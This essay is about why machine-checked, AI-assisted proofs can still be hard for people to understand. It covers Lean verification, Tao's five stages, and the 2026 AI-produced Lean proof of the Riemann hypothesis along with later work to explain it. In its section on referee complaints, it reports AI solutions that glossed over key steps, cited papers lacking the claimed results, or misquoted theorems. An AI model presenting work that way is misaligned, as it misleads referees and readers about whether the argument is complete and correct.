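# Making AI-assisted work understandable to people, beyond making it checkable

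## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

Making AI-assisted work understandable means presenting it so that people can learn how it works and why it holds, beyond confirming that it is correct. The need has grown because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research reports faster than people can absorb them, while methods for checking such work have improved a great deal. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where people can establish that a result is right and still have no idea why.

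A puzzle from 1946 illustrates the difference between checking a result and understanding it. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the same total area as the board. Can they cover it?

They can't, and a program can show this by trying every arrangement. Starting from the top left, it finds the first bare square, lays a domino on it (rightwards or downwards, so there are at most two ways), goes on to the next bare square, and backs up whenever it gets stuck. Eventually it runs out of possibilities, which proves that no arrangement works.

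A program that settles the question for one board has to start afresh for a 10×10 board, and the work grows fast as boards get larger. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, report results for a standard solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. When the solver has to write out its reasoning as a proof, the proof for a 20×20 board has more than 65 million clauses, each roughly one line of the argument. Another program can check such a proof line by line, but it is hard to imagine a person learning anything from reading it.

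We can number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and call a square white if its two numbers add up to an even number and black if they add up to an odd one. This is the usual chessboard pattern, with 32 squares of each colour. The missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), have sums of 2 and 16, so both were white, and the cut board has 30 white squares and 32 black. A step to a neighbouring square changes the sum by one and therefore changes the colour, so every domino covers one white square and one black, wherever it lies. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 white squares, so they cannot cover the cut board.

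That is the entire proof, and it depends on colours that the question doesn't need. Somebody had to think of adding them. Harvey Mudd College offers the puzzle to teachers as an example of how adding structure to a problem can reveal structure it already has. The colours also help in machine proofs. When Bryant and colleagues built the colour mismatch into theirs as a running count modulo 3, the proofs stayed under a million clauses for boards up to about 140×140.

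Unlike someone who has only watched the search finish, a person who has followed the colouring argument can explain the result to someone else in a minute and reconstruct it a week later from the word "colours". They can also say which assumption matters. The two missing squares must share a colour but need not be corners, so the same count rules out a covering when any two white squares are removed.

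They can also use the idea on problems without dominoes. Suppose a chess piece moves one square at a time, sideways or up and down. Can it start in one corner of a full board, visit every square exactly once and finish in the opposite corner? Every move changes the colour under the piece, and the tour takes 63 moves, an odd number, so the piece must finish on a different colour from the one it started on. Opposite corners have the same colour, so no such tour exists. Solving a new problem that needs the same idea in a different form is called transfer.

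Someone who has really got hold of the idea also knows where it gives out. Remove the two neighbours of a white corner, both of them black, and then two white squares somewhere far away. The counts match, 30 and 30, but the corner square has no neighbour left to share a domino with. A person who had merely memorised "count the colours" would get this one wrong. (With just one square of each colour missing, a covering does always exist, but the proof takes a different idea: a closed loop through all 64 squares, which the two gaps cut into stretches of even length.)

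We can define *checking* a result as establishing that it is correct or that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must satisfy. A person or a machine can do this. *Understanding* a result, or absorbing it, means being able to explain it, say why each main part is needed, and use its ideas on a new problem.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Opaque proofs do not have to come from machines. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that needs only school algebra. Five is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is one as well: 4² + 7². This always happens, and one line proves it:

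(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree. Where ac − bd came from remains a mystery.

Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each number has a norm, a² + b², which is the number multiplied by its conjugate, a − bi. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of squares, a² + b² and c² + d², is therefore the norm of (a + bi)(c + di). Multiplying this out gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, whose two parts are the odd-looking expressions in the algebra.

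Both proofs are correct, and a reader can check either in a few minutes. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as whether each step is correct.

Avigad describes understanding a proof as a set of abilities, which includes being able to justify each inference and to discover that proof and others like it. He argues from how people talk about understanding. When asked what it means that a student "understands" complex analysis, a teacher will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly.

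Avigad argues that a theory of understanding only has to describe abilities, as long as the description is rich enough to include high-level ones such as seeing an analogy between two fields. He is responding to an objection he raises himself, that education researchers often treat abilities as outward signs of understanding and place the understanding itself in the deeper conceptual knowledge that lets a student apply a procedure to unfamiliar problems. His position seems right, at least for practical purposes, because applying an idea to unfamiliar problems is itself an ability that someone else can test.

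Avigad deliberately leaves open what sort of thing can have the abilities he counts as understanding, so a neural network could understand mathematics in his sense. Some systems may well do so by now, but that doesn't help a person who has to explain the network's proof and can't.

### What a proof assistant settles

Checking, meanwhile, has become a job for machines. A proof assistant is a program in which a person or an AI system writes a proof as code, and which checks every step mechanically. Lean is the one that many AI provers use. At its centre sits the kernel, a small piece of code that, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing except check proofs. Around the kernel there is a much larger body of automation for finding and writing them. A mistake in the automation does little harm, because whatever the automation produces still has to get past the kernel. (Kernels can have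 bugs as well, and Lean (2026) repaired a serious one in July.)

Before a kernel can check anything, somebody has to write a formal statement, the claim in exact symbols. McCarthy (2001) did this for the chessboard puzzle in *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*. The board is the set of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 7. The mutilated board is that set without (0, 0) and (7, 7). A domino is a set of two adjacent squares of the board. The theorem is that no set of non-overlapping dominoes exactly covers the mutilated board.

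The exact wording of the statement matters. If someone mistakenly types "three squares" instead of "two", the statement is still true, simply because 62 is not divisible by 3. A proof assistant's kernel would accept a proof of it, but that proof would show nothing about dominoes, which cover two squares.

Lean's manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted file, so that a separate tool can compare it with what the submitted code proves. This check still depends on the person having written the statement correctly.

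People make mistakes when they translate real problems into formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of formally stated open problems, uses the word *misformalization* for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. The cause can be a translator's error or a vague original. Paul Erdős's problem 978 was vague, and several attempts to formalize it led to extra hypotheses being added to the problem itself. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, lists further defects from an audit of the same collection. One problem concerns the smallest triangle that a set of points must contain. The formal version allowed the same point to serve as more than one corner, and allowed areas to be negative, so a proof of it did not settle the geometric question. The formal version of a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spheres lacked a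 standard condition, and somebody refuted that version without refuting the conjecture itself. Spotting such a defect takes a person who knows what the problem is about, so even checking requires some understanding.

Even if the statement is right and the kernel is sound, people may not understand the proof. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a computer scientist considers what formal proof gives mathematicians besides certainty, and asks readers whether a verified proof of P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of theoretical computer science, would satisfy them if they couldn't understand it. One reader replied that formalizing can teach people a good deal. After the mathematician Terence Tao and collaborators formalized a recent theorem of theirs, they could change an early step and immediately see the improved final constant. The work had also forced one contributor to find a simple argument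 to replace a heavy borrowed theorem. The reader is right about people who do the formalizing themselves, but when an AI system does it, presumably nobody learns the lesson.

### Thurston on what mathematics is for

The best-known account of what a checked result can still lack is William Thurston's 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer, started from the question of how mathematicians advance *human understanding* of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He judged mathematical work by whether it lets people think more clearly and effectively about the subject, and saw theorems and proofs as a means to that end.

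Thurston's first example was the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computation, and a long controversy followed. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the proof, because people believed the theorem and still wanted to understand it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to find the ideas that make the eventual human proof important.

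The more telling evidence in Thurston's essay comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems in an area of mathematics called foliations, and published the main ones in a terse style that assumed a great deal of background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He believed that plenty of good questions remained, and that people were leaving because his proofs were hard to learn and left others nothing to take credit for. With his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds, he instead spent years explaining his ways of thinking, mailed notes to about 1,200 people, and held back some theorems. That field flourished.

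There are only two cases here, both told from memory by the man at the centre of them, and the subjects also differed in other ways. Still, the foliations story is about the closest thing we have from before AI to a test of what happens when correct results arrive faster than a community can absorb them.

Thurston was also defending himself, which people who quote him often forget, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their reply to him, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they conceded that mathematicians communicate badly, but warned him against generalising from his own exceptional powers, since informal channels might be enough for him and not for others. They also took him to want less rigour, which is unfair, since he explicitly denied it. Their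 warning has more force, because a feeling of understanding doesn't guarantee that a proof is right, and most people need something firmer to build on.

One part of Thurston's essay is out of date. He considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, because mathematics got its reliability from people thinking critically about ideas. Anyone who was sure of a proof had usually come to know its ideas in the process. Now people can be sure of a proof without knowing its ideas, because a kernel, the small program at the core of a proof assistant, has checked it.

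### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an August 2026 essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) works out what follows from that separation. He tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving and has to revise his answer four times.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. That goal alone invites many wrong solutions, so the solutions must also be verified. But nobody may understand a verified proof, including the people who prompted the tool, so the goal has to include explaining it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow. Even a clear explanation may go unread, so the community also has to digest the result, accept it and use it in its own research. The last stage is incorporating the result into the standard theory of the field, where textbooks present it in its natural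 generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

For centuries, mathematicians could leave most of this unsaid because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Whoever solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique, which other people then took up, taught and wrote books about. The number of solved problems was therefore a decent proxy for the rest. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and AI companies have strong financial reasons to target solved problems.

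If proofs become easy to generate and nothing else changes, he argues, work will pile up at every later stage. Proofs will arrive faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. The resulting papers will overwhelm referees, who are volunteers, and the community will be unable to work all the published results into definitive form. Speeding up one stage moves the backlog to the next, so better automatic verification, for instance, would leave more verified proofs waiting to be explained.

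For the sake of argument, Tao assumes that AI can do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at reasonable cost. That assumption looks safe given the second round of the First Proof project, which he cites. Experts graded AI solutions to ten research problems whose answers had never appeared online. Seven of the ten received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, for tens to hundreds of dollars of computing per problem.

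There is less evidence so far for the backlogs themselves. Tao's main example is the online database of Erdős problems, which already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but experts haven't volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to. Dozens of proofs is still a small number, and Tao admits that refereeing was under strain well before AI. He says the case that worries him most, a verified proof of a major result that nobody can explain, may come soon.

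His remedy is mainly to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of putting results into their final form. He would also bar authors from publishing what they cannot explain. Thurston wanted a similar shift in 1994, when he complained that mathematicians rewarded each other with "theorem-credits". At that time, proving a theorem at least took somebody months of thought, and that person understood it by the end.

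## How far have people got in understanding the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The case that worried Tao arose about three months after his essay, with the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, once extended to complex numbers s, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part 1/2.

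This is a statement about prime numbers. Euler found that the same sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the zeros carry information about how the primes are spread out. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below any point can be from the predicted number.

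### The release and the first day of checks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, 17,374,215 lines in all, and a four-page note, but no paper. Alpöge gave two reasons for not writing one, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a psychiatrist's history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. He had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

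The main checks took about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, every file had compiled without errors, and by about 18:17 Lean's kernel had rechecked them all. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, then accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran similar checks and finished the next day, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). His run of the second kernel covered 1,484,729 separate definitions and theorems, many of which Lean generates automatically.

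On 21 November the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release. First, the formal statement has to be right, and Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people had confirmed that it does. Third, the code has to prove that exact statement, and two independent tools found that the statement it proves matches Mathlib's. Fourth, the proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, and two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

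The hypothesis is true, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The joint statement leaves it to mathematicians to explain the new ideas.

The proof still drew objections. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) is an independent audit of the archive, written in response to a claim that the proof is invalid. A trivially true predicate is a condition that everything satisfies. Including one doesn't invalidate the proof, because the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, and the final theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions. But it can mislead human readers, who naturally assume that a named condition serves a purpose.

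### The half that people can explain

Bartosz Naskręcki drew one of the first maps of the argument, an illustrated atlas with fourteen components, each linked to the Lean code. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he summarizes the proof as one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it.

The estimate concerns a weighted count of primes and powers of primes up to y, minus its expected value. This difference behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero that the hypothesis is about. A zero with real part 1/2 contributes a wave whose height grows like √y. If there were a zero with real part 0.7, the height of its wave would grow like y to the power 0.7 and eventually far exceed √y.

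So it's enough to prove an upper bound on the leftover, only slightly higher than √y, that holds over long stretches arbitrarily far out. In the atlas, a stretch runs from Y to Y to the power 3/2, for example from a million to a billion. No lower bound is needed, because a wave that swings down also swings up. The upper bound rules out zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The zeros come in pairs, mirrored across the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none with real part less than 1/2 either.

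That explains half the proof, and Naskręcki also had a kernel check this half separately, with the ceiling as an assumption. The atlas names the tools used to derive the ceiling (chains of about √x "theta lifts", Galois representations, bounds from Iwasawa theory) and points to the lines of code that use them, but a reader who doesn't already know these tools mostly learns their names.

Rubinstein's guide goes further into the same material. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He wrote it with three AI systems and restricted it to the zeta function itself. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, which Rubinstein proves from published theorems. The main inequality is again an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses, stated in classical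 terms, and proves none of them outright. He calls the guide a work in progress and lists what remains to be written up.

This is useful because a number theorist can take one of the thirteen hypotheses, understand what it claims without reading any Lean, and work on it alone. But the second version still assumes the hardest part of the proof, and is 101 pages longer than the first.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is another kind of map, an interactive treemap of the code itself in which each rectangle is a file that opens when clicked. It shows where most of the archive lies and which files depend on which (the longest chain of dependencies has 203 links). It is much less reliable on what the files are about. A program estimates each file's field of mathematics from the terms in it, and the results agree with a language model's classification only about half the time. Another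 volunteer linked the code to Alpöge's own timeline by searching for names and reading parts of the code.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge mentioned in his note a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge called this a "joke" the following Monday. He explained that he finds big numbers funny and couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had made the document as long as he could. He said the real figure was about 60,000 pages and bet that most of it was unnecessary.

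Landymore contrasts this with a human-written proof of under 1,000 pages, released the same day. The comparison is a bit unfair because, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models had reported problems in the human-written proof within about eight hours.

Volunteers tried to shorten the Lean proof by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese report on the shortening, this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers did find that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest constructs the tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib had never included.

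On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a far shorter proof of the same five theorems in the *grh-lean* repository. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation, while Sernau and colleagues gave directions and advice. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) traces definitions and theorems across three versions of the proof. It cites the repository's notice, which describes the new version as "a rewriting".

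Sernau has described the method only briefly. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then collapsed the definitions again. This let him simplify across files, where repetition is hard to notice when reading them one at a time. Some parts needed new mathematical arguments. By the next day the compact edition had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, under six kernels.

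The rewriting comes in two editions:

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 14.7 million | about 17.4 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because the code itself is longer. It also has more comments, but the first column excludes them, and the ratio there is still about four.

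The sum-of-two-squares identity shows how this can happen. Lean can prove it with a single command, `ring`, which amounts to multiplying out both sides and comparing them. The proof by norms takes many more lines to establish the same fact because it requires its own definitions and intermediate steps, but readers need those lines to understand where ac − bd comes from.

Sernau's compact edition is written only to minimize line count, which favors using a one-word automatic command wherever one will do. A readable edition has to split a long argument into named intermediate results, and in Lean each of these usually has to restate its assumptions. It also has to write out steps that an automatic command could prove, so that people can follow them. I expect these choices account for much of the difference in length, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

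According to Jay, Sernau stressed that only machines had verified the new version so far. No mathematician had read it from beginning to end, and it came without a paper.

### Writing out the hard half

*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) appeared within days. It follows the readable edition but relies only on published mathematics, never on the Lean code, and runs to almost 700 pages. Jay had guessed that the compact edition would correspond to just under 1,300 pages, based on Alpöge's joke figure. With the corrected figure, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is close, presumably because a written proof can cite a known theorem where Lean needs the full proof.

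Liu's outline gives a rough picture of how the hard half works. The strategy derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a nonzero polynomial that vanishes m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, counting repeats. There are therefore at most k/m solutions, and a larger m gives a better bound.

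Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing m times over, so the new proof uses a chain of m theta lifts instead, one for each repeat. Each lift turns one kind of automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another kind. The proof replaces the polynomial with a determinant built from these functions, and it replaces the fact about degrees with an equally simple one, that a whole number other than zero can't be smaller than 1 in size.

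Liu bounds the determinant from above and from below. A quantity R, which measures the leftover in the prime count, enters the upper bound m times over and with a minus sign, so a large R would make the determinant impossibly small. Together the two bounds give

D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2D·I₀

Here D is the dimension of a space of automorphic forms, and n is the dimension of the part that the construction reaches, which is nearly all of it. A is a large term common to both bounds, and L and I₀ are errors. Since n is at most D and practically equal to it, the A terms drop out and leave roughly

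mR ≤ 4L + 2I₀

Liu takes m between √x and 2√x, where x is the number up to which primes are counted. Dividing by m therefore shrinks the bound on R by a factor of about √x, which gives the square root in the ceiling. Fukui mentions that the chain length, √x, was what struck Alpöge, understandably, since the whole result depends on it.

All of this works only if the errors are small enough, and most of the pages are devoted to showing that they are. Liu's closing part, which gets from the ceiling to the zeros, takes about seven pages. The part that bounds the determinant from below takes about 230, and the parts on orbital integrals, theta lifts and Galois representations together take roughly another 320. Someone who has followed the inequality above knows what those pages are for but couldn't reconstruct them.

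The Lean proof also doesn't establish that Liu's paper is correct, because the kernels checked only the code, and a written argument can differ from the code in ways that matter. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. Liu thanks a reader for pointing out an error, which suggests that at least some of the text has been read carefully. But Liu also credits AI systems with help in drafting, reasoning and auditing, so we can't tell from the 700 written pages how much of the argument any one person could explain at a blackboard.

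On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Few people are better placed to explain it, since Thorne's research is on Galois representations and automorphic forms. Thurston thought mathematicians undervalued informal channels such as talks. A talk can convey the proof's strategy to a full room, but not several hundred pages of estimates.

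*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) appeared the next day and builds on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average over "inert" primes. A prime is inert if it still doesn't factor when we allow numbers such as a + bi. For example, 3 and 7 are inert, but 5 is not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). The proof uses other number systems of this type, but the idea is the same. Holtz finds that it's enough to sample the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, because this keeps all the information about zeros to the right of the line.

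Holtz also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate on a single space, in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which may help someone find a simpler proof of it. Holtz stresses in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound itself. Readers therefore get a shorter route through the half of the proof that Naskręcki and Rubinstein had already explained, and a cleaner statement of the other half, which still lacks an explanation.

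Explanations have begun to pile up, much as Tao expected verified proofs to. *Pruned or Rewritten?* lists an exposition by Zhuk that had reached edition 9.0 by 23 November, three days after the release. *The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, sets out another Lean version as ordinary mathematics. Fukui mentions a unit-by-unit reading of the compact edition by AI agents, which no human had refereed. For general readers, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an interactive guide, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), at Casey Dunn's request. Six of its eight chapters cover the hypothesis and its background, and one covers the proof. AI has made such guides easy to write, but a specialist still has to read them to find out which can be trusted.

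### What is still missing

The proof's main idea has already transferred to new problems. On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, a company that builds AI for mathematics, independently released preprints that extend the result to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems, including the numbers a + bi. According to Liu, both use the same determinant strategy but get there by substantially different routes. The extensions therefore go beyond copying, but AI systems were so heavily involved that it's hard to tell how much of the transfer came from people's own thinking.

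People also disagree about what kind of proof this is. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to the way the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching deeper than any person could. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, adds that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had suggested in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas.

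The brute-force comparison seems only half right. This proof has an idea that fits into a few paragraphs and has already worked on other zeta functions, whereas a search through domino arrangements contains no idea that would help on a larger board. But the estimates that support the proof's idea may well include a good deal of brute force.

Nobody has yet given a short explanation of why the errors are small enough, or worked out which tools the argument needs. The original archive included a part connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in algebraic number theory. Someone studying that version could reasonably have concluded that the conjecture had something to do with why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Five days later Sernau found a different argument and removed that part.

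## Why are machine-written proofs hard to read, and what helps?

The Riemann proof would be hard to read however it was written, because the mathematics is hard. To see what the writing adds to the difficulty, we need theorems that people already understand. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared them with Euclid's own.

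### Proving Euclid again

The *Elements* builds geometry and number theory out of 132 definitions, 5 postulates (for example, that a straight line can join any two points) and 5 common notions (for example, that things equal to the same thing equal each other). Each proof may use these and any earlier proposition. In the experiment, a separate AI agent worked on each proposition. It received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, but no human proof, and had to record each item it used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra went through it once each. Li and colleagues took the human proofs and their references from Thomas Heath's English translation.

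They measured how similar two proofs are by dividing the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two items out of four, an overlap of 0.5. On the same proposition, the average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but only about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid.

The AI proofs also relied far more on foundations. Definitions, postulates and common notions made up about 40% of Opus's citations, against 13% of those in the human proofs. When the models cited other propositions, they tended to choose ones from further back than the human proofs did.

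Proposition 5.18 is an extreme case. In modern terms, it states that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Euclid assumes this is false and derives a contradiction using three propositions from the same book. The AI proof directly checks that the new ratios satisfy the definition of equal ratios. The two proofs share no citations.

Opus often re-proved what Euclid had already established as a proposition, a habit Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". Where Opus took a genuinely different route from Euclid, nearly half of its extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof also depended on indirectly. People establish intermediate results partly to save themselves that effort, but the researchers suggest that a model treats everything on its list as equally good material.

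The AI proofs were longer too. Euclid's proofs average 314 words in Heath's English translation, compared with 375 for Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable. But Astra, which wrote the shortest AI proofs, cited foundations the most, so citing them doesn't by itself make a proof long.

Telling Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect on what it cited. Making theorem statements from earlier books easier to look up helped a little, but foundations still made up more than 40% of its citations.

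There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The 0.68 figure compares a model with itself, so some resemblance is expected. Different models also generally resembled each other more than they resembled Euclid, but they varied widely. Fable took a different route from Euclid in only 34 propositions, while Astra did so in 161. The comparison includes only one human author, and two human geometers working separately might not overlap by much more than 0.37 either.

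Some of the difference is probably because the agents had to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves a lot of obvious things unsaid. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same argument as Euclid's and differed only in how detailed the citations were.

Most importantly, nobody in the study read the proofs to learn from them. Li and colleagues expect a proof to be harder to follow if it keeps referring to distant material, which seems plausible for long proofs. The opposite could easily be true for Proposition 5.18, because a reader who knows the definition of equal ratios may prefer a direct check to a proof by contradiction that depends on remembering three other results.

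### What expert readers complain about

Tao, a mathematician, finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI proofs close to flawless, but says the proofs often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over, or even obscure, the newest and most interesting part of the argument. They also tend not to explain how the result relates to earlier work or give an overview that would help a reader decide whether to go on.

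In June, referees for the First Proof project also noticed repeatedly that AI solutions handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. About 30 mathematicians had graded 39 solutions by four AI systems, without knowing which system had written which (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Some solutions relied on "standard arguments" at the crucial step, or cited papers that don't contain the claimed result.

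One solution, to a problem about tropical geometry, was generally lucid and readable, but it spent a long time on easy material and had only a vague paragraph in place of the most important step. All the referees rejected it. Another solution, about random differential equations, misquoted a theorem at the step it described as key. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding that error.

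Correct solutions also drew complaints. Two solutions to a problem about lattices were complete and essentially flawless as mathematics. A referee found the technical arguments in one so "interleaved and unmotivated" that the solution was difficult to check line by line. The other followed the same general strategy as the human solution, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

One solution was so pedantic that referees lost the train of thought, and another spelled out that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1 to justify a step. A third used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. None of the solutions to two problems in geometry and topology included figures, although readers in those areas depend on them.

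The referees thought one solution was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. It came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the only system given a single plain prompt, which included a request for careful lemmas. The same prompt also produced the lucid solution with the missing step, so asking for structure isn't enough to ensure a complete proof.

By October the mathematics had improved, but the writing still lagged. First Proof (2026) had referees score exposition separately in its third batch. The best system, ProofCouncil, which coordinates several models, got nine out of ten problems right, but its writing was uneven from problem to problem. About a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, reports that four received full marks.

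Tao also warns of the opposite fault, a proof that is "too slickly written". In a human proof, the author's struggles usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. Readers can use these to see where to slow down. If an AI system removes them along with the typos, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the proof is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

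Terence Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes he wrote when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out. But the young Tao was not a typical reader, and presumably many others gave up on the same page. An author can also mark the difficult step without making the reader suffer, with a sentence such as "everything so far is routine, and the next lemma is where the new idea comes in." This gives the reader most of what those traces provide.

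Formal proofs are even harder to read, because hardly anyone writes them to be read. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, argues that developers design proof assistants mainly to certify results and only secondarily to communicate ideas. He proposes letting people state definitions and theorems in a formal language without having to prove every detail formally. This sacrifices some certainty but makes the text closer to ordinary mathematics.

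Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, compared Lean proofs by AI systems of the time with versions cleaned up by hand. For one competition problem, about whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation, the clean version has three steps: show that y² is at most 517, conclude that y lies between −22 and 22, and try every case. Much of what the AI systems had written was irrelevant. They seemed to underuse Lean's automatic commands, spelling out things that a single command could have done. Their developers had rewarded them only for proofs that pass Lean's checks, and Macbeth thought that such systems could learn to trim the obvious clutter.

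Macbeth prefers proofs with a few large steps, each a standard calculation with a clear purpose, and describes this style as hard to write but easy to read. Such a proof can still leave the reader wondering how anyone found it. For an Olympiad inequality about the sides of a triangle, Macbeth writes down an expression that is clearly never negative, because it adds up squares multiplied by positive quantities, and then says to expand and halve it. Anyone can confirm that this works, but the origin of the expression is as mysterious as that of ac − bd in the one-line proof about sums of two squares.

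### Rewriting one proof

What would a better proof look like? The usual advice is easier to judge on an example. Some primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, such as 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23, and there are infinitely many of them. Here is a proof with the faults that Tao and the referees describe:

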